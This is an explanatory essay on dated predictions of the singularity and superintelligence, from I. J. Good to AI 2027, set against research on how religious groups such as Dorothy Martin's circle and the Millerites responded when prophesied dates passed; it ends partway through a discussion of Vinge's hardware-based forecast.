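# How singularity and AI risk communities responded when predicted dates passed

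## Who made dated predictions of superintelligence, and when a date counts as passed

Since the 1960s, some people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence have predicted when this will happen, and several of their dates have passed. The best documented forecasts come from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer; Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to a 1990s email list; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to build such a machine and later warned against building it; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor; and the small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most of them were active in a few overlapping communities, whose members kept writing and arguing after the dates had passed. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied religious groups whose predicted dates passed, and have made definite claims about what believers do next.

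### The singularity and related terms

The *singularity* is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which events are supposed to become hard or impossible to foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces the word to a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in which John von Neumann talked of technological progress approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) uses the word for the creation of superhuman intellect, which would not have to involve an artificial mind. It lists four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

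A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a lower standard. It means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though not necessarily better than people do. Some definitions of AGI require the ability of an average adult, others require that of an expert in every profession, and some include physical work. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine fulfills a forecast.

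The *intelligence explosion* is the idea that links AGI to superintelligence. The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good set it out in 1965, and Bostrom credits him with the first clear statement of it. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. People would need to make only the first ultraintelligent machine, and human intelligence would then fall far behind.

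This argument does not establish when the first such machine will appear or how quickly the rest will follow. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the change takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century. Nobody could miss a hard takeoff, but if a forecaster's year fell in the middle of a soft one, observers might confidently disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

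### From the Extropians to the AI risk community

The first regular forum for these ideas grew out of a magazine, *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, a history of the movement, Max More and T. O. Morrow printed fifty copies of the first issue in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and *A Double Feature on the Extropians* calls them "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". The singularity was one of many topics they discussed, along with life extension, space and the uploading of minds into computers.

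Vinge's idea received serious discussion, though. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list. The invitations, which Hanson printed in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, went to Good, Clemmensen, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and also to established scientists such as Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. These people did not agree about dates, so when one person's date passed, the group as a whole had not been wrong. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that AI would never bring any very sudden change.

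A more committed group broke away in 1999. Yudkowsky (1999), in an email to the Extropians titled *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He reported three standing complaints about the old list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Members of the new list had to be approved, and its rules excluded general debate about the future and reserved it for projects, money and requests for help. Yudkowsky hoped to attract AI researchers and "Internet tycoons". In this usage, a *singularitarian* was someone who worked for the singularity as well as expecting it.

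The singularitarians soon had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to give it those values, and most of the institute's research turned to that problem. MIRI now holds that the default outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction, and calls for a complete stop to AI development until researchers know how to prevent that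 outcome.

Yudkowsky's blog posts of the late 2000s gave rise to the community blog LessWrong. The *AI risk community*, the people and organisations who work on the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, grew around LessWrong and similar institutions. In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Jon Evans (2023) traces today's debate about AI risk back to the Extropians' list. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Keach Hagey (2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.

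The shift from hope to alarm changed what a passed date meant. A singularitarian in 1999 saw a year without a singularity as a failure, while someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone sees it as a reprieve and has much less to explain away.

### Four forms of dated forecast

A forecast needs a fixed date before anyone can say it failed. The deadline in "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats the claim. The writer Charles Platt pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge responded by adding calendar years to his own prediction.

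The simplest dated forecast names a single year, as Clemmensen did with 2006. It fails if that year ends without superintelligence. The only ambiguity is whether "by 2006" means before the year starts or before it ends, a difference of at most twelve months.

A forecast that gives a range of years can be wrong because the event comes too early or too late. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so its arrival in 2001 would have counted against his forecast, as would its continued absence in 2031. Nothing can refute the forecast between those years, but the chance that it will come true falls as years pass without the event. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 90% chance evenly over 26 years and puts the other 10% on later years. After 22 years with no event, about 14 percentage points remain within the range and 10 beyond it, so the chance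 that the event will still come in time has dropped to 58%. This calculation considers only the passage of time, and news about the machines themselves may raise or lower the figure a lot. People also misjudge such forecasts by forgetting the later date. The website Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *Vernor Vinge*, lists the forecast as having failed in 2023, thirty years after his essay, although Vinge had named 2030.

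Kurzweil published a list of many separate predictions, sorted under 2009, 2019 and 2029. Such a list doesn't fail as a whole when a date passes, so someone has to grade each prediction. The total depends on how strictly the grader reads the wording and on whether a prediction about portable computers counts as much as one about machine minds. A forecaster can get most of the list right and still be wrong about its most interesting predictions.

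A prediction is hardest to score when it gives a most likely year inside a wider range. The *AI 2027* group treated 2027 as the most likely single year but gave later years substantial probability. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still sees an 80% chance that 2027 will not be the year. If 2027 passes without the predicted event, that is mild evidence against the forecast. The real test comes at the end of the range, and if the forecaster never stated an end, there is no clean test. Readers, however, tend to remember the year in the title. Yudkowsky likewise gave both 2008 and a range of 2005 to 2020, so 2008 could pass without disproving the range.

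Judging whether a prediction failed requires knowing what event it predicted, as well as the date. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and people have since quoted this as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level intelligence. The quoted sentence was false in 1980 on any ordinary reading, but it is less clear exactly what Simon had predicted.

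### Good's forecast for the twentieth century

Good wrote in the same 1965 article that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody had built one by the time the century ended on 31 December 2000.

Good's date has certainly passed, but the size of his error is unknown because "more probable than not" could mean any probability above 50%. Good took probabilities seriously. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* explains that he was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a degree of belief and updates it on evidence, and that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. One standard measure of a forecast's error, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts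 as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Good meant 51%, his score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got for a forecast of 50%. If he meant 95%, it is 0.90.

Muehlhauser collected other dates that Good gave. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (roughly 1972 to 1989), provided that it came within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion itself. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 he moved his central date sixteen years later. None of the dates had arrived by then, so this was an ordinary change of mind rather than a response to a failed prediction.

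Good led no movement, and no organised group had committed itself to his forecast for the twentieth century. The Singularity Institute was five months old when the century ended and had its own dates. Since hardly anyone was there to be disappointed when Good's forecast expired, the case is useful for working out how to score a dated prediction, but it doesn't show how communities respond when a date passes.

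| Forecaster | Year made | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Before the end of 2000 (more probable than not) | Expired |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Dan Clemmensen | 1990s | 2006 | Expired |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Around 2000 | 2008 | Expired |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Around 2000 | 2005 to 2020 | Expired |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Milestones for 2009, 2019 and 2029 | Partly expired |
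| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027 as the likeliest year | Still open |

The last column shows whether each predicted date has passed. There is no serious dispute that superintelligence had failed to arrive by the dates that have. MIRI, which would have every reason to notice its arrival, still describes smarter-than-human AI as something companies have yet to build.

### What the surviving evidence leaves out

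Nearly all of this history comes from people who wrote online and whose messages survive. Even the Extropians' archives have a gap of about a year and a half between the earlier and later ones, according to a reader commenting on *An Interactive Version of the Extropians Mailing List*. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong history *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found that the site holding the old posts had blocked search engines, and could not tell why anyone thought the posts from before 1998 were private. The singularitarians' list is even less accessible because Yudkowsky told members to treat any post not marked public as semi-confidential, so outsiders probably know least about the most committed people.

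People also tend to remember striking forecasts, sometimes including ones that may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many errors in the article and gives several reasons to distrust it, but the forecast remains one of the most quoted in the field. Most early AI researchers published no timeline, and the sceptics among them may have had less reason to write one down. Later collections of forecasts were skewed as well. Of the 65 forecasts that contractors working with MIRI assembled and Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from one fairly tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists, many of them on the Extropians list or its successors.

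The recorded reactions to a passed date come mainly from people who stayed in these communities, and they may have had the most to defend. Someone who predicted in 1998 that superintelligence would arrive in 2006, but lost interest and stopped posting in 2003, would have left no record of a reaction when that year came.

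## What religious groups did when prophecies failed

### Dorothy Martin's flood

Research on failed prophecies grew out of one small group in the American Midwest. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, was a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she wrote down messages predicting that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would first carry her followers to safety. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The couple ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult. Some believers gave up jobs, studies or possessions they no longer expected to need.

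Three social psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the predicted flood in a newspaper. They were already studying what believers do when a prophecy fails, so they joined the group along with several paid observers, all posing as sincere enquirers. *When Prophecy Fails*, their 1956 book about the group, gave the members false names and called Martin "Marian Keech".

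According to the book, the group avoided publicity before the flood date. Members gave interviews reluctantly and let in only visitors who seemed to be true believers. On the evening of 20 December they took off everything metal, including zippers and bra straps, and waited for a visitor from space who would lead them to a saucer at midnight. Nobody came, and they sat for hours, mostly in silence. Martin began to cry. At 4:45 in the morning she wrote down a new message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the little group had spread so much light. That afternoon the members telephoned newspapers and asked for interviews. On Christmas Eve they sang carols in front of some 200 onlookers, hoping that spacemen would still land.

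Festinger explained this turn to publicity by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting beliefs. Someone who quit a job because of a predicted flood that never came can stop believing the prophecy, but then has to admit that the sacrifice was pointless. Or they can keep the belief and look for new support for it. Converts provide that support, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The theory therefore predicts, surprisingly, that people will try hardest to win converts just after events have proved them wrong.

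Festinger, Riecken and Schachter did not expect this of every believer. They set five conditions:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. The person has committed to it by taking important steps that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it unmistakably.
4. The refuting events occur, and the person recognises them.
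5. The person has the support of other believers.

*When Prophecy Fails* argues that conviction and commitment make a belief hard to give up, while acknowledged refutation puts pressure on the believer to abandon it. According to the book, a believer alone would usually yield to that pressure, but believers who had each other's support could keep believing and would then try to recruit others. The book also applies this theory to earlier movements, including the Sabbateans, Jews whose messiah converted to Islam in the seventeenth century, and implies that it could explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion.

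### What the sealed papers contained

Luke Lyman reported in *The Spectator* that Festinger's family donated a box of his papers to an archive on condition that it stay sealed for 70 years. The box, at the University of Michigan, contains the observers' notes, transcripts and telephone logs. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared these records with the published book, *When Prophecy Fails*, and concluded that every major claim in the book is false. His article appeared online in November 2025 and belongs to a 2026 issue of the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*.

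He first disputes the supposed rise in proselytizing. The theory requires a quiet group to start seeking publicity after its prophecy fails, but Martin's group had sought it for months beforehand. In April 1954 she recorded messages from several extraterrestrials telling her to look for followers and tell the world about them. A message in May told her to "spread the news, tell the story, and be fearless in the doing". Other messages assigned publicity to Charles Laughead and told Lillian to send copies to every flying saucer club in the country that the group could reach. In August, Charles wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers about the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed the letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, with news of a planned book of Martin's teachings, and printed a second letter in October. Martin also told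 observers that the local police were watching her because of her work with high-school students.

Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker because it dates from the last days before the predicted flood. On 18 December, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day the researchers wrote that Martin was handing callers over to "lieutenants". The group had already waited in vain for a saucer on 17 December, so a defender of the theory could say this activity was a response to that disappointment. That argument does not apply to the messages and letters from April to October.

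The book also judged similar events by different standards. In early December a salesman of cemetery plots came to Martin's house, and she and another member spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The authors treated this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December Martin lectured a visiting Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The authors presented that visit as showing how much energy the group now put into winning people over.

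The observers had become important figures in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and later pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of her prophecy. After a relative expressed concern about the Laugheads' children, a psychologist came to check on them, and Williams told her to stop the investigation. A university administrator who knew about the study then told the psychologist to drop it.

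Riecken's conduct on the night of the predicted flood undermines the book most, because the psychologist's performance directly prompted the two best pieces of evidence for dissonance that night, a speech by Laughead and Martin's Christmas message. Martin first produced a different message to explain why nobody had come. Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense" and walked out of the house. When Laughead followed, Riecken said that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about how much he had given up, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory. He went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message.

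Despite this encouragement, the group soon broke up. Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, found no leadership and no sign of recruiting. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital. Members gave money for her escape and living expenses, though Ray noted that they were not giving it to the cause. In 1955 Martin told the UFO magazine *The Saucerian* that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". *When Prophecy Fails*, published the following year, described the faith of Martin and the Laugheads as firm and lasting. Lillian Laughead's article in an occult magazine in February 1955, two months after the flood date, discussed alien footprints but did not mention the prophecy.

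Readers could have found some of this without the archive. The 1956 book reports that 33 people attended the meetings in East Lansing, the Laugheads' home town. Eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts, and the other eighteen could "hardly be called members". A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely. An article in Discover raised doubts using only the 1956 book, which shows the group breaking up within weeks and offers little evidence that anyone apart from Martin believed for more than a few days.

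### Whether Kelly overstates the case

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on proselytizing "a bit narrow". He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954 and kept working with people who claimed contact with extraterrestrials. Martin led new followers under the name Sister Thedra until her death in 1992. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had similarly criticized scholars for treating Festinger's theory as true only if believers proselytize after a failure, and for ignoring the rest of it.

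Kelly answers that *When Prophecy Fails* set this standard itself. It treats the Millerites, a Christian movement that expected Jesus to return in 1844, as refuted when the date passed, but never argues that they should have given up Christianity. By the same rule, a general belief in flying saucers doesn't show whether someone still believes in Martin's flood. That is a fair reply to the book, but Gulyas's observation still holds. A person can abandon one prophecy but keep the beliefs that made it plausible, and those beliefs can then lead to another prophecy.

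"Recanted" also oversimplifies what Martin did. She told *The Saucerian* that she had not expected a physical rescue, which is a claim about her past beliefs rather than an admission that they were wrong. Charles Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both statements save part of the prophecy by giving it a non-literal meaning. They still support Kelly's main point, since neither Martin nor Laughead was defending the flood prediction or the Christmas message by then.

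Martin may have been sincere in her later account of what she had expected. By July 2025, many people in Japan had heard a prophecy that a major disaster would strike the country on 5 July. Sakakibara and Ozono surveyed the same 318 adults on 3 July and again on 10 July for *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*. In the second survey, people remembered less belief in the prophecy, less anxiety and fewer precautions, such as stockpiling, than they had reported a week earlier. These were members of the public, most of whom had risked little, so the result does not apply directly to someone in Martin's position. But it means that a believer's later account of what they expected is poor evidence of what they expected at the time.

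Kelly's charge that the authors knew their central claims were false goes a little beyond his evidence. The notes prove that they interfered far more than they admitted and left out recruiting that they had recorded. The notes do not settle whether Festinger privately thought the theory had failed or had convinced himself that the recruiting before the predicted flood did not matter. As Gulyas also points out, the case does not settle whether cognitive dissonance is sound as a general idea, which psychologists have tested for decades in experiments unrelated to prophecies. But the narrower claim that a group will recruit harder after its prophecy fails has lost its main support.

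### Groups that believed and did not recruit

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden had cast doubt on that claim in 1962 with a study of a Pentecostal congregation that expected a nuclear war. Members believed that the prophecies of their leader, whom the researchers called Mrs. Shepard, came from God. They believed that a third of humanity would die, and that they would survive, receive miraculous powers of healing and lead a campaign to convert the world. They built and stocked fallout shelters fifty miles from a city that they thought a bomb would hit.

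On 4 July, 135 people went underground. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that nearly a quarter left early and the other 103 stayed for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out. A few hours after they emerged, she asked the congregation whether they had "had victory", and they shouted that they had. The members decided that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world.

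Reporters followed the congregation before, during and after its stay underground, so it had an audience, but it made no extra effort to win converts. Kelly cites the study as evidence against both enduring conviction and proselytizing, but Sanada (1979), in an article about a Japanese sect, summarises it as showing that the members' faith grew and only the fervour for converts was missing. The details of the victory meeting fit Sanada's reading better. If Sanada is right, people who have just been proved wrong can become more convinced without trying to convince anyone else, and Festinger's proposed mechanism, in which winning converts relieves the discomfort, isn't needed to explain their stronger conviction.

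Conviction also fell in other groups. Balch and his co-authors studied a breakaway Baha'i sect whose leader, Leland Jensen, predicted an apocalypse. According to Kelly's summary of their results, the failed prophecy left the sect smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic.

Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger group, and their recruiting is easy to observe because members have a duty to preach from door to door. The Watch Tower Society, which directs the movement, has revised its calculations about the last days several times. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, divides those revisions into four periods, starting with the founder, Charles Taze Russell. By the Society's later chronology, the first 6,000 years of human history ended in 1975, and many Witnesses expected the present world to end that year. In a 1989 article, Richard Singelenberg found that the failure harmed Dutch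 Witnesses' efforts to win converts. Joseph Zygmunt had reviewed the movement's earlier failed predictions in 1970 and found that proselytizing fell after them too.

Recruiting can drop because members try less or because the public listens less. Kelly, who summarises both studies, does not separate these causes, and the theory predicts only how hard members try. Even so, neither study found the surge it predicts. The movement survived 1975 and now has several million members, so the dip in recruiting did not start a collapse.

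Chryssides questions whether "failed prophecy" is the right description. He argues that biblical scholars and the Watch Tower Society do not share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that can turn out false. A believer who thinks of prophecy mainly as a way of understanding God's plan has less to explain when a predicted year passes, although outsiders will still remember the year.

### The Millerites after 1844

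William Miller, a lay student of the Bible, calculated the best-known failed date in American religion from a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be purified after 2,300 "evenings and mornings". According to St. Mary's University's *American Millennialism, Millerites, and Cognitive Dissonance*, he read each evening and morning as a year and counted from 457 BCE. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843, but a strict count ends in 1844 because there is no year zero between 1 BCE and 1 CE.

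According to Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), Miller first expected Christ to return in October 1843 and twice moved the date into 1844. By then he had an estimated 50,000 followers. The last date, 22 October 1844, became known as the Great Disappointment. Miller told his followers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment," but few of them were willing to say the same.

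Some proposed new dates, including one in 1854, and fewer people accepted each successive date. Others concluded that the chronology was slightly wrong and that Christ would come soon, on a day nobody could know. That position gradually became an ordinary belief in the second coming.

Hiram Edson, who led a group of believers at Port Gibson in New York State, found an explanation that kept Miller's date. His group had waited in his barn until midnight on 22 October. At dawn some of them went home, and the rest prayed with Edson until they had persuaded one another that God would show them their mistake. They then set out to encourage other disappointed believers, and on the way Edson thought about Christ's role as high priest in the temple in heaven. Miller's followers had expected Christ to leave the temple that day and come to earth. Edson decided that Christ had instead entered its innermost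 room for the first time that day, and had work to do there before returning. Nobody could check this claim, and the people who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists.

*When Prophecy Fails* says that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton jokes in reply that "the several million present-day Millerites were not informed of this fact". The tradition did survive, but its present size is weak evidence of how many of the original 50,000 left in 1844, because a small remnant can grow to millions over 140 years.

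### Melton's alternative

Melton, a historian of American religion, argued that most groups have a system of belief as well as rituals and friendships, and that the prediction is only one part of this. Members can therefore lose the prediction and keep the rest. He thought that Festinger and his colleagues had misunderstood what holds such groups together. They had assumed that a group forms around its prediction, in which case a failed prediction ought to destroy it. Outsiders see only the date, so they are surprised when the group carries on.

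Zygmunt had described three ways for a group to adapt. It can admit that it got the date wrong, blame some force inside or outside the group for delaying the event, or insist that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton considered the third the usual long-term solution and called it *spiritualization*. The group reinterprets the visible event it had predicted as an invisible one that happened on time. It only has to admit that it misunderstood the prophecy, and nothing can refute the new version.

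He added a social process, *reaffirmation*, in which members meet, pray, sing familiar hymns and repeat what they still agree on. The two processes help each other. Edson, for example, arrived at his reinterpretation while he was out consoling friends. At this stage a group tends to turn inwards, the opposite of what Festinger expected.

Melton's clearest case is the Universal Link, a loose network of spiritualists that began in England. In 1961 Richard Grave reported visits from a Christlike figure called Truth, who promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. For six years members spread the message in Europe and America. They expected a spectacular event visible to everyone, but none occurred. Nellie Cain, who belonged to a spiritualist society in Michigan, soon wrote that people had been disappointed because they had taken the words literally.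 A year later she described a great outpouring of spiritual energy over the previous twelve months. Melton found no noticeable increase in proselytizing, even though the members were scattered and could give each other little direct support.

Cain's response exposes a weakness in Festinger's five conditions. The fourth requires the believer to recognise that events have refuted the prophecy. Someone who says it came true invisibly has not recognised this, at least not for long, so the theory does not cover them. If Melton is right that most lasting groups end up denying the failure, the theory applies only to the short period before the denial. Almost any group that fails to recruit could then count as an exception, which makes the theory hard to test.

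Melton's own argument has a related problem. He chose cases in which observers had described how a group adapted, and a group that broke up soon after its prophecy failed would leave little to describe. His claim that prophecy "seldom fails" within religious groups may be true only of groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them.

### How many groups survive

Lorne Dawson reviewed the case studies in 1999. He warned against relying on Martin's group, because the researchers and their paid observers made up a large share of its members. He also thought Festinger had exaggerated the importance of proselytizing, which was only one of several ways of coping. But he agreed that many groups survive a failed prophecy, and most scholars of new religions accepted this for a quarter of a century.

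Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that earlier research overestimated how often groups survive a failed prophecy. The literature suffers from survivorship bias because surviving groups are easier to find and study than dead ones. Even in the published cases, he finds, the most common outcome was the end of the group.

As part of his argument, Kelly checked the cases that others had counted as survivals. Melton and Dawson both included Martin's group, which dissolved almost at once. Kelly says that two of Melton's five cases disintegrated immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can establish what became of a fourth, which leaves one clear survivor. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although according to his source it no longer existed.

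These corrections are enough to reject the idea that groups generally survive. Kelly's title makes the stronger claim that a failed prophecy destroys them. To support that, he would need to know how long similar groups last when no prophecy fails. His article on Martin quotes Greg Eghigian, a historian of the UFO movement, who found that local saucer groups were short-lived, some lasting only a few months. Martin's group might have broken up in 1955 anyway. It also faced police attention and a court case over the Laugheads' youngest daughter, and *When Prophecy Fails* attributed the group's end to such outside pressures. Nobody has compared groups whose dates failed with matched groups that never set a date.

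Kelly also found that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better after it fails than groups that depend on personal revelation or on a leader who claims psychic powers. The Millerites may show why. When Miller's date failed, his followers could blame his reading of the Book of Daniel and still trust the book, and any of them could propose a better reading, as Edson did. Martin's followers had no such text to go back to, so if she was wrong about the flood, they had little reason to trust her about anything else.

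A failed prophecy may also go unnoticed, a possibility Christopher Bader raised in the title of his 1999 article, *When prophecy passes unnoticed*. Studies like Hardyck and Braden's begin with a congregation that has made a strong public commitment to a date, and such congregations may be unusual. When few members cared much about a prediction, or a leader made it in passing, its failure may cause no crisis and leave no record for researchers to find.

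### Eight possible responses

The studies describe eight kinds of response, and a group often shows several, either in succession or in different members. The evidence comes from only a few groups, so "common" and "rare" are rough judgements. None of the responses depends on religion, so AI forecasters could respond in any of these ways.

1. People leave. A young woman whom *When Prophecy Fails* calls Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first saucer failed to appear and never came back to Martin's group. Leaving is common, and researchers probably undercount it, because people who drift away seldom explain themselves to anyone.

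2. Someone admits the error. Miller did so after the Great Disappointment. Plain admissions by leaders are rare in these studies, and Miller's did not persuade most of his followers to make one.

3. The group sets a new date. Jensen, the leader of the Baha'i sect, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995, as Balch and colleagues found when they returned to the sect, or about one every nine months. New dates are common, especially soon after a failure, though the Millerites' experience suggests that each one convinces fewer people. A milder form occurs outside organised groups. In the Japanese survey, people who had believed strongly in the July 2025 disaster became more generous after the date about how much later it could happen and still count. They did not change their standards for where it had to strike or how many people it had to kill.

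4. Believers claim that the prophecy came true in a non-literal way. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, then 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, which later disappeared, and died within weeks without giving birth. One of her followers, George Turner, taught that God had taken Shiloh straight from the womb to heaven. This is common among groups that last, and Melton thinks it the most common solution in the long run.

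5. Believers blame human error or an unmet condition. Turner said that Shiloh would return in 1820, and when that failed too, a rival named John Wroe taught that the child would come only after God's people had passed through a period of testing. He gave no length for it, and Melton noted in 1985 that Wroe's successors were presumably still waiting. Explanations of this kind are common, and they often accompany a new date or a non-literal reading.

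6. The group denies that anyone gave a firm date. After leaving the fallout shelters, Mrs. Shepard's congregation went back to its written record of her prophecies and decided that none of them had predicted an imminent attack. The members had misinterpreted them. Clear cases are uncommon in these studies. The response is easiest when the original wording was vague, or when followers were more definite than their leader.

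7. Nobody mentions it. Martin's later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and none of them defends or describes the prophecy of 1954. Kelly wrote to a woman who had learned to channel messages after attending one of Martin's gatherings in 1986, and she showed no familiarity with it. Silence may be very common, but researchers can rarely count it, since they usually choose a group because someone has made a noise.

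8. The group proselytizes more. The standard example is the telephone calls that Martin's followers made to newspapers on the afternoon of 21 December 1954. The group had sought publicity for months before that, and the burst lasted only a few days. Hardyck and Braden found no increase among the people who had sheltered from the bombs, Melton found none in the Universal Link, and the studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found a decline. On this evidence the response that made the subject famous is rare.

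## Vernor Vinge: not before 2005, not after 2030

Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, so nobody has yet had to explain why the singularity didn't happen within it. The same paper also gave an earlier date, 2023, which has passed. For years before then, interviewers and audiences asked Vinge whether he still stood by his forecast.

### The two claims of 1993

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He began by predicting that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then made the stronger claim that this intelligence would actually be created within the next thirty years.

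The first claim is much harder to refute than the second, which had a clear test in 2023. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029, a defender of Vinge could argue that the computers of 2023 were already powerful enough to run it and lacked only the right program.

Vinge added his range of 2005 to 2030 in parentheses, to answer Charles Platt's complaint about thirty years of such promises and to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity". The later year is seven years past the end of his own thirty-year forecast, so he probably expected the event by 2023 and would have been surprised if it took longer than 2030. He may have had an even earlier date in mind, since he wrote that he might be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which would put them around 2013, though twenty may just be a round number. Still, people who quote 2030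 as the year Vinge predicted are treating the end of his range as its middle.

### The hardware argument

Vinge based the forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine as intelligent as a person before computers were as powerful as a brain, so the date depended on how far computers were behind the brain.

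Experts disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain's computing power. Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which might make the gap a factor of ten billion.

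If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a popular version of Moore's law, closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, so computers would match the brain in about 2007. A gap of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which moves the date to about 2042. Moravec's range, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032. That is close to Vinge's 2005 to 2030, although Vinge did not say he derived his years from it.

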